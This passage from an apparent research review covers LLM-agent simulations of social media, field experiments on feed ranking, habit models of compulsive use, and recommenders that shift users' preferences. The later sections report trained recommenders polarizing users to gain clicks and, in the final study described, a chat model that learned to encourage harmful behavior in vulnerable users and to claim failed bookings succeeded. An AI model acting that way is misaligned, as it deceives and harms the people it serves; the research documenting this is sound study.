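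In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues gave 100 synthetic users political leanings and activity levels from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. Over 21 simulated days, opinions changed in much the same way as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a mathematical model of opinion change, so the language model may not always add much. The posts varied less in tone and toxicity than real ones. Changing the settings, including replacing a feed of popular posts with a random one, made no significant difference over ten runs of each combination. This could mean that the feed doesn't matter or that the synthetic users were too alike to respond to it.

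Results also depend on the language model and, as Ye and colleagues found, the initial network. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced an earlier echo-chamber simulation with GPT-4o-mini. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, simulated users still changed their beliefs but no longer came to resemble their neighbors.

### Experiments on real feeds

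During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

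Researchers disagree about how much this shows. Some worry about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues add that turning a ranking off may not undo its earlier effects. People who found accounts through the ranked feed may keep following them after it is gone.

To test this, the researchers ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

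| | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Affective polarization | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant effect |
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, not significant |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the political range past about 5% of the population. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People who later turned the ranking off kept following such accounts, which may explain why turning it off had no effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default.

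Over two weeks in February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the first ten in chronological order. Each user then rated both sets. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that the ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other side. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, so it doesn't show whether people became more hostile over time.

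Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the ranking of hostile posts on X, moving them down for one group and up for another. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a language model identified posts that, for example, attacked political opponents or supported violence. Gauthier and colleagues report that the reranking changed affective polarization. People with fewer hostile posts in their feeds also spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

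These findings are compatible with the studies that found no effect on affective polarization. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only how prominently hostile posts appeared. So even if turning off the whole ranking has little effect, a specific ranking change could still be harmful.

The 2026 study of 715 X users mentioned earlier compared posts with the users' answers to a survey about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. It did not measure hostility or changes of opinion. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) is more detailed and makes a narrower claim, that the posts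 people liked or reposted generally matched their values, while the posts they replied to matched less well. Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values.

Gault reports that X's former head of product attributes the drop in such posts, mentioned earlier, to a 15-fold boost for predicted replies to friends' posts. A simulation could try to predict the effect of that change, but checking the prediction would require X's internal data.

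### Where the results can be compared

The table pairs each simulated result with the closest result from real people.

| Question | Synthetic users | People | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ranking by engagement promote hostile posts? | Popular posts from everyone were more toxic than those from followed accounts | Twitter's ranking showed more hostile posts than a chronological feed | Same direction |
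| Does a chronological feed reduce the influence of partisans? | It increased their advantage in followers | People on the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts | Seems to differ |
| Does a chronological feed make attention more equal? | Yes, by a large amount | Not measured across a whole platform | Not possible |
| Does a chronological feed reduce hostility to the other party? | Not measured | No detectable effect | Not possible |
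| Does promoting less hostile posts help? | Less toxicity, slightly more ties across party lines | Changing the rank of hostile posts affected feelings about the other party | Compatible, but different outcomes |
| Do recommendations push opinions apart? | Variance rose slightly | Average views became more conservative | Not possible from averages |

Simulations and field experiments agree most closely on hostile posts. Törnberg and colleagues noticed that their synthetic users responded to upsetting posts from the other side, which made those posts more visible. Three years later, the study of 715 users suggests that the same loop occurs on X. This agreement is encouraging, but many people had written about the loop before 2023, so the language model could have learned it from its training data.

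It is also uncertain whether the results on partisans disagree. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, the chronological feed still included posts from strangers. On X, it contained only followed accounts, so people had fewer chances to discover new ones. The simulation's strong partisans are also not the same group as conservative accounts on X. A fairer test would have to simulate X's two feeds and count the same kinds of accounts.

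A simulation that used the same feeds and measures as the field experiments might still correctly give a different answer, because it changes the feed for the whole network, including the people who write the posts. The field experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so, like most A/B tests, they could hardly detect effects that depend on many people having the new feed. Simulations may therefore be most useful for estimating those effects, but the field experiments can't be used to check the estimates.

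### Simulations modeled on a field experiment

None of the simulations above was designed to predict the result of any of these feed experiments. Two others were designed to match field experiments on social media, but neither measured polarization.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated ways to increase engagement with reliable news. They used GPT-4o-mini to play 15,000 users and kept the 13,835 who took at least one action. At each of 20 steps, a user saw 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow.

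| Feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two news posts added, with celebrities shown as the authors | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the effects of adding news with a 2024 field experiment by Yu and colleagues, who had increased the share of news in people's feeds. Because the amounts of added news differed, they calculated

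efficiency = rise in news's share of engagement / rise in news's share of the feed

Two news posts out of 40 raise news's share of the feed by about 5 percentage points. News's share of engagement rose by 6.5 points, so the efficiency (the rise in engagement share divided by the rise in feed share) was roughly 1.3. The simulated and human effects had the same direction and similar efficiency but different raw sizes. The outcomes weren't identical either, since the field experiment measured how much news people watched.

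The largest simulated effect has the least support. Moving two posts near the top increased news actions 60-fold compared with the unchanged feed, but Li and colleagues had no matching human result for this version. People may overlook a post because they never scroll down to it. The language model received all 40 posts in one prompt, so the effect must come from how it processes the order of text. Post order might affect people and the model similarly, but the simulation's match with human results for adding news doesn't show that it does.

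*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a Facebook experiment on voter turnout. In the real experiment, messages encouraging people to vote directly raised turnout by 0.39% and produced about 60,000 additional votes. Another 280,000 came from the recipients' influence on others in their network. The simulation reproduced the general pattern but tended to produce larger effects. Simulated effects are often too large, as in the marketing tests, so this isn't strong evidence for the paper's suggestion that the original experiment may have underestimated the messages' full effect.

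Gauthier and colleagues' experiment would be a more demanding test of whether simulations can predict polarization. A simulation would have to predict a conservative shift when the ranking is turned on, almost no change when it is turned off, and no effect on affective polarization in either case. A simulator that exaggerates every effect would fail. The language model's training data would also have to predate any account of the results.

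### Real people in a synthetic network

Another approach is to put real people in a simulated network and measure their reactions. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), 122 people recruited online used a social network whose other users were played by GPT-4o-mini. The study examined the effects of emotional language, group identity and biased recommendations, and compared participants' responses with its predictions about how emotional the discussion would seem and how strongly group identity would stand out.

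This design avoids guessing how a person would react to a hostile post. It also lets researchers control the whole conversation, which they can't do on a live platform. The participants know they are in a study. But how emotional a discussion seems is different from how someone feels about the other party weeks later. The synthetic users also have to post like real ones, but Composta and colleagues' results suggest they may be too uniform.

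### What a simulation can show without validation

Larooij and Törnberg, who use simulated users in their own research, argue in their review of the field that language models make an old problem worse. Critics of earlier agent-based models complained that researchers could adjust the rules until they got a familiar pattern. Language models add randomness, biases and decisions that nobody can fully explain, and they can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. Yet many studies check only whether the results look plausible. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations have neither the simplicity of formal models nor the empirical support of methods based on data.

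The main defense of simulations is that they can be useful without forecasting anything, by showing that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) gives an example using a simple rule-based model. Its users don't seek out like-minded company, and they leave a community only when nearly everyone there disagrees with them. Even so, each departure makes the community less mixed, which can lead to more departures until it is almost uniform. Under some conditions, personalized feeds reduce this segregation because they keep dissatisfied users from leaving.

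That result is good evidence that segregation need not come from the feed. It doesn't show what caused the segregation on a particular platform, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The review gives the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which segregated neighborhoods emerge from individuals' preferences about their neighbors. Critics objected that the model ignores causes such as structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans in certain neighborhoods.

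The argument from sufficiency is weaker when a language model plays the users. Anyone can read the rule in Törnberg's model and decide whether it is realistic. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, the preference for following one's own party comes from GPT-4o-mini, so there is no written rule to check. If GPT-4o-mini exaggerates partisanship, as language models often do, that alone could segregate the network. Larooij and Törnberg found the same basic patterns with two other language models, which makes a quirk of GPT-4o-mini less likely but doesn't rule out a bias that all three share.

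If a simulation suggests a plausible mechanism for polarization, the platform has reason to look for its effects in the live test. For example, if a simulated ranking change makes strong partisans more prominent, the platform can track which accounts gain followers and survey people about their views of the other party.

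## Compulsive use: modeling habit, fatigue and self-control

Compulsive use is harder to measure than polarization because it depends on how much a person would choose to use the app on reflection, which a platform's logs don't contain. Researchers look for signs of it in what people regret, what they try and fail to cut back, and what limits they set for themselves. Regret is the easiest to ask about but probably the weakest evidence, since people may feel they ought to say they use their phones too much. Limits are more convincing because people who set them are blocking something they expect to want later.

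### An experiment with bonuses and limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, collected all three kinds of evidence. In spring 2020, they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much, and on average they wanted to cut back by about a third.

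To measure habit, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Cutting back made it easier for these people to keep using the apps less after the payments ended. They used them 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the first three weeks afterward, and 12 minutes less in the next three.

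To measure self-control, they gave a random 60% of participants a way to set daily limits for each app. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people could extend the limit only after a delay or not at all. Nobody got a reward for setting limits, but 89% set ones strict enough to matter, and 78% still had them in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who simply enjoys an app has no reason to pay for a lock on it. (The surveys did walk people through setting limits, and the researchers expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.)

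They then fitted a model in which past use builds up a habit stock. With their main estimates, and with each period lasting three weeks, it is

new stock = 0.30 × (old stock + use)

use = (appeal + temptation) / 2.68 + 1.15 × stock

Use is measured in hours per day, and appeal and temptation are measured in dollars per hour. Appeal is what the person values when planning ahead, and temptation is the extra pull at the moment of choosing. Temptation is estimated at $1.09 per hour, which directly adds 24 minutes of use a day. Those minutes raise the habit stock, which raises later use, so the long-run effect is roughly double, at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

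The 31% comes from the model and was not measured in the experiment. The researchers assumed that limits remove all temptation, which probably makes the figure too low. On the other hand, the model predicts that the effect of limits will grow as habits fade, but in the experiment it shrank slightly.

Participants also differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They warn that the data predate much of the growth of short video and include nobody under 18. They also point out that overuse doesn't make social media harmful on balance. They put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, compared with estimates of $50 billion to more than $300 billion in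 benefits to users from individual platforms.

For a simulator, the most important feature of the model is that appeal and temptation affect use only through their sum, so a log of minutes, however long, isn't enough to separate them. The experiment could separate them because it also recorded what people did when they had a way to restrain themselves.

### How a small push grows

Habit also makes the timing of a test matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's daily use in minutes follows

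use = a + 0.1 × stock

next day's stock = 0.9 × (stock + use)

If a is 6, use settles at 60 minutes and the stock at 540. A ranking change then raises a to 7. On the first day, use rises to 61 minutes, which lifts the next day's stock to 0.9 × (540 + 61) = 540.9 and the next day's use to 61.09. Use keeps rising by small amounts for months.

| Time since the change | Extra minutes a day |
|---|---|
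| First day | 1.0 |
| Two weeks | 2.2 |
| Three months | 6.4 |
| One year | 9.8 |
| In the end | 10.0 |

A two-week A/B test would measure an average increase of 1.6 minutes, less than a sixth of the final effect. Real habits seem weaker than this and quicker to form. In the model fitted by Allcott and colleagues, a lasting push has about half its final effect in the first three weeks and nearly 90% by the fourth three-week period, so a three-month test would measure most of it.

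But a test can catch the increase without showing that it's harmful. A longer test exposes the problem in RecSim's clickbait example because engagement eventually falls. When users form a habit, engagement keeps rising, so a longer test makes a compulsive design look even better.

### More time, less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness. Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive self continues automatically with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For every item, the user gives up W, the value of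 whatever else they could be doing.

expected items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the items the user watches after that self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to stop eating. The table uses invented values, with v at 1.5 and W at 1.

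| Design | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Better videos | 0.92 | 0 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Hard to stop | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Hardest to stop | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self never opens the app. If a platform kept raising p and changed nothing else, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. They would be longest at the point where the user gets no net value from visiting.

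Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that is both more moreish and more valuable. For such content, engagement and welfare rise together up to a point, then diverge. Their model has no habit stock, and it assumes that a user's reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Real people are less accurate. In the 2020 experiment, the comparison group underestimated its future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded participants of their recent use. So people may keep coming back for some time after their visits stop being worthwhile.

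The table also shows what can go wrong with a simulator validated on page visits, the main outcome in the 55 food-platform tests. Even if the simulator predicted the number of items in every row perfectly, it would rank both "hard to stop" and "harder to stop" above "better videos", because it would be predicting the wrong outcome. A satisfaction score might reveal the difference, but in these simulators the language model generates that score, and a match on page visits is no evidence that the score is right.

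### Synthetic users that know when to stop

Most simulated users are designed to tire, not to use a product compulsively. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, the language model infers the user's fatigue, curiosity and boredom before each action. A/B Agent gives each user a budget that browsing uses up. Zhang and colleagues added this budget to end unrealistically long sessions, because their simulated users explored too many pages.

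A budget like A/B Agent's can make the average session the right length, but it can't represent someone who wants to leave but doesn't. Interesting pages use up less of the budget, so a feed that is hard to stop using would lengthen the session, but the simulation would treat the extra time as interest. The budget also refills before each session, so a month of heavy use would not change it.

A language model can write about craving, since its training text includes many accounts by people who stayed up too late with their phones, but a simulated user also has to act on it. Craving requires past use to make the simulated user more likely to come back, and tolerance requires the same amount of use to satisfy the user less than before. Listing past sessions in the prompt might produce either effect, but nothing in the prompt determines how strong it should be or how quickly it should fade.

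Late-night loss of control seems easier to simulate. ContextSim, the simulator in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, already includes the time of day, mood and energy. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* checked whether simulated activity happened at realistic hours, but that doesn't show whether users stayed up later than they had planned. ContextSim also has the model write out a thought before each action, weighing the options against the user's goals and constraints. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this means the reflective self makes every decision, whereas people who scroll at 2 a.m. mostly don't weigh their options after each video.

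### AddictSim: learning from viewing logs

The closest attempt so far to simulate compulsive use with a language model is probably AddictSim, which Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, built from the logs of short-video apps. They first fitted an equation to the logs:

preference score = a × C − ½ × b × C² + w × C × T

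C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video, and T is a discounted total for earlier videos in the same session. The preference score adds the predicted probability of a click to the share of the video the person watched. If w is positive, earlier viewing makes the current video more attractive, and the researchers count this as addiction.

They used about a million views by 10,000 volunteers, as well as the Kuaishou data mentioned earlier. On average, w was positive in both datasets. Preference rose for the first 6.7 minutes of viewing among the volunteers and for 4.9 minutes on Kuaishou, then fell as people tired. Data from an online shop showed almost no such pattern.

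Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to predict how long a user would watch each video. They rewarded predictions that scored highly under the fitted equation, first using one equation for the average user and later a separate one for each user. On the volunteers' data, the trained model's error in total watch time per session was 70% lower than when the same model was only prompted, and 11% lower than with the best alternative training method. Prompting alone never produced the second half of the curve, in which people tire, which is some evidence against relying on a prompt to simulate fatigue realistically.

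Finally, they used AddictSim to test two algorithms that reorder videos to give each category a fairer share of attention. The simulated peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They conclude that more varied recommendations can reduce addiction.

The result is hard to interpret. The logs don't record regret or self-imposed limits, so someone absorbed in a cooking series could produce the same curve as someone who can't stop. A peak at 6.7 minutes is also a strange sign of addiction, since few people would regret a session that short. The reordered feeds contained more unpopular videos, and simulated users may have tired sooner because they liked those videos less. No real users tried the feeds, and the study used the same equation to guide the training and measure the outcome.

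The equation doesn't capture habit in the sense of the 2020 experiment either. T resets to zero after an hour's break. In the main analysis, its weights shrink tenfold from one video to the next, so it depends almost entirely on one or two videos. Watch time also appears on both sides of the equation, through C and through the share of the video watched, so some relationship between the two sides is inevitable.

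Xu and colleagues mention that AddictSim could also help platforms schedule content so that adults keep coming back without burning out. A simulator that finds the point where viewers tire can help a platform reduce use or extend it.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) instead simulates users who learn by trial and error. They move between four states: healthy, neutral, interacting with the recommender, and suffering aftereffects. The researchers average 900 runs for each combination of settings, and they count a user as addicted once it learns a strategy that is worse than the best one available. This definition is closer to compulsive use than a curve of watch time is, because the researchers know what would be best for each simulated user. But they know this only because they set the rewards, so a platform can't use the share of simulated users who become addicted to estimate how many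 real people would.

### Combining habit equations with a language model

A more promising design would use equations fitted to human experiments to track habit and temptation from day to day, and a language model to read each post or video description and judge how it affects a particular user. Some simulators already combine the two methods. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated video app, described earlier, users' tastes drift with what they watch, and old experiences fade along a forgetting curve unless the user keeps recalling them. PsyBer-Agent updates its users' energy and satisfaction after every item. But drifting tastes and falling energy don't measure the gap between what people do and what they would choose in advance.

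The model from the 2020 experiment shows what that gap would add. In this example, two hypothetical ranking changes each raise long-run average use by 10 minutes a day, one by making the feed more appealing and the other by making it more tempting. The first column uses the experiment's estimates.

| Minutes a day | Before | More appealing feed | More tempting feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 153 | 163 | 163 |
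| Use without self-control problems | 105 | 115 | 105 |
| Excess use | 48 | 48 | 58 |

In both cases, the direct push is only about 5 minutes, and habit adds the rest. The equations can calculate that growth but can't determine which column a new ranking belongs in. The language model would have to judge that from the content by separately estimating how much the user would value each item on reflection and how hard it would be to stop afterwards.

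Existing human data can't show whether a language model can do this. The app in the 2020 experiment recorded which apps people used but not what they saw in them. Its data showed, for instance, that people set stricter limits on Facebook than on Instagram, but not which posts they were trying to avoid.

A platform could collect better data by offering limits to users in both arms of its A/B tests. If people under the new ranking set stricter limits, or extended them more often after reaching them, that would suggest the ranking was more tempting, even if they never complained. Allcott and colleagues note that people can immediately override most limits built into phones, and suggest that even a short delay may help by separating the decision from the temptation. With enough such tests, the platform could check whether the videos a language model rates as hard to put down are the ones that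 make people want limits.

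## Manipulation: testing whether a recommender changes what users want

A recommender trained on long-term engagement can learn to change people's tastes, without anyone intending it, when some tastes produce more clicks than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes might produce more clicks. The platform may have more content for them, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

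### A two-step example

Suppose a feed shows someone two videos in a row. The person has broad tastes and clicks on 30% of general-interest videos. They click on a first video about a coming economic collapse only 20% of the time, but seeing it makes them more interested in the subject, so they click on a second one 50% of the time. The numbers are invented.

| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
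|---|---|---|
| General | General | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| General | Collapse | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |
| Collapse | General | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Collapse | Collapse | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |

A short-sighted recommender, which maximizes only the next click, starts with a general video and has no reason to change. A far-sighted one uses reinforcement learning, which means that it tries different choices and learns which lead to the most reward over time. It values each first choice as

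value = expected click now + γ × best expected click afterwards

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The general video is worth 0.30 + 0.30γ and the collapse video 0.20 + 0.50γ, so the recommender starts steering once γ exceeds 0.5. Nothing in the calculation represents persuasion. The system only learns that more clicks follow one choice than the other.

The numbers would be the same if the second subject were opera and the person were delighted to have discovered it. Only the first case might be manipulation, but a tester can't distinguish the two from the clicks.

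### Hidden incentives in a news recommender

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that keeping a recommender short-sighted can fail to prevent manipulation. The paper's simulated news recommender predicts which article a user will click, and its training rewards only the accuracy of each prediction. Users become more interested in whatever type of article it puts on top, and how much they like that article affects how likely they are to return. Accuracy can therefore rise because the predictions improve, or because the users who remain are easier to predict.

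The researchers then added population-based training. They ran 20 copies of the recommender in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The reward for each prediction stayed the same, but this selection favored copies whose users had become predictable. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with selection, and users' interests changed sooner and by more. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained with selection also changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, those trained with selection changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders can improve their chances of being copied by changing their users.

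The researchers programmed users' tastes to change in this simulation, so the result shows only how the training method affects the amount of change. They also tested a simple game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A system that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) should never cooperate. Yet in three of five runs with this setting, Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived.

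Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between groups of users so that no copy would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The problem may also arise without unusual training methods. A platform that keeps whichever versions do best in long A/B tests is also selecting for engagement over time, and it could end up favoring versions that change their users.

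### Polarize first, please later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a far-sighted recommender with Q-learning on five simulated users. It showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

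With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom the rule didn't affect, it followed the user's tastes. The same phases appeared with partisan users who weren't included in training.

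An example with an invented figure shows how starting with opposing articles can increase total clicks. If each opposing article multiplies the click rate for the user's own side by 1.25, three of them raise the "strong left" user's rate from 40% to the 75% limit. The 30-article session then yields 3 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.75 = 20.6 clicks, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout at the original rate.

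A cruder recommender, which chose the first ten articles at random and then stayed with the source that had the best click rate, got about as many clicks as the trained one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one did almost as well. But about three of those ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the cruder recommender also polarizes its users and may get some of its clicks that way.

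The study's most useful contribution may be its definition of when a recommender exploits user tampering. A recommender does this if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training if recommendations couldn't affect users' tastes. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation by training the recommender twice, once with users' tastes frozen, which isn't possible with real people.

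In some later models, users can resist recommendations. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), people who always click end up with a weighted average of their own opinion and the recommended one, much as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, while people who gradually use the platform less drift back to their original view. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks, where some users deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. A simulation that leaves out users who resist may overstate how much a recommender can change people's opinions or preferences.

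### Measuring change against a baseline

Krueger and colleagues, and also Kasirzadeh and Evans, wrote the rules for how tastes change themselves, while Carroll and colleagues tried to learn those rules from past behavior. Carroll's team trained a neural network on sequences of ten recommendations and choices to estimate each user's changing preferences from the choices alone. The users were simulated, so the team could compare the estimates with the true preferences. The network did almost as well as a method given the true rules, but it needed an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

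To measure unwanted change, they value each item a user picks by the user's current tastes and again by a baseline:

excess change = sum over chosen items of (value by current tastes − value by baseline tastes)

If an item is worth 0.8 to someone now but would have been worth 0.1 under the baseline, it adds the difference, 0.7. The two baselines are the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. A penalized recommender maximizes the sum of the current value and the values under both baselines, instead of the current value alone.

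The simulated users choose more consistently when their tastes fall in certain regions, so a recommender can do better by shifting their tastes toward those regions. The table shows average totals per user.

| Value of chosen items | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Short-sighted, penalized | Far-sighted, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
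| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had zero or negative value by either baseline. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30% compared with the unpenalized far-sighted version, which few companies would accept. Compared with the ordinary short-sighted version, the loss was only 8%.

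A real platform couldn't look up its users' true tastes and would have to rely on the learned model. For an unpenalized far-sighted recommender trained against that model, the estimated sum was 7.17, but the true value was 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true value 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the recommender that manipulated users was more than twice the true value.

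The choice of baseline is a value judgment. In an invented example, politics makes up 20% of someone's interests at first and would make up 50% after a year with a new recommender, 35% with a random one, and 45% with the current one. The excess under the new recommender is then 30 percentage points over the initial share, 15 over the random recommender, or 5 over the current one. Comparing with the initial share means treating every change as suspect. Comparing with the random recommender means treating a random feed as neutral, though such a feed reflects whatever creators upload, and in the simulation it moved users' tastes too. Comparing with the current recommender, as an A/B test would, ignores all the influence it already has. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes of someone who knew all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed, but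 no such person exists.

### The objection that all learning changes preferences

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticizes a definition that counts any significant change in preference as manipulation. That definition would include a documentary that gives someone a lifelong interest in birds, which few people would call manipulation.

One approach is to remove the recommender's incentive to change users' tastes without forbidding change. Krueger and colleagues prefer this because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) trains a recommender to ignore any reward it would gain by changing users' preferences. In Krueger's news simulation, this slowed the drift in tastes but did not stop it. A related method rewards the recommender according to a fixed model of what the user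 likes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if someone becomes interested in politics on their own, such a recommender will keep showing them too little of it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, relative to a baseline. It treats preference change as natural and argues mainly against large or rapid shifts that the system causes, especially when they leave the person worse off. However, limits on size and speed alone don't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, so they would block a sudden new interest in opera but allow a gradual move towards believing conspiracy theories.

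A platform could also ask its users what they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. But people's answers may change along with their tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal model in which the same event can be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones, or the reverse. A recommender that has thoroughly changed someone may therefore get that person's approval. Asking people both before and after the change would at least reveal where their answers differ.

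### Chat assistants that singled out vulnerable users

The clearest demonstration that training can teach a system to manipulate a small minority of users comes from chat assistants, not recommenders. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In most of the experiments, the same model played the users who gave the ratings.

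In one setting, simulated users talked to the assistant about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while advising everyone else appropriately. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

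The attempted repairs had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%.

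Williams and colleagues tested no real users, and they wrote the vulnerability into the simulation. They argue that the result matters if a small fraction of real people would give such feedback. The result also shows why a platform shouldn't rely on average satisfaction. If satisfaction falls from 7 to 2 for 2% of users and stays the same for the rest, the average drops by only 0.1. And if the synthetic users are too typical, the simulation may not include the vulnerable 2% at all.

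### How persuadable are synthetic users?

To predict manipulation, simulated users would have to change their minds about as readily as people do, and in response to the same things. Recent measurements suggest they don't.

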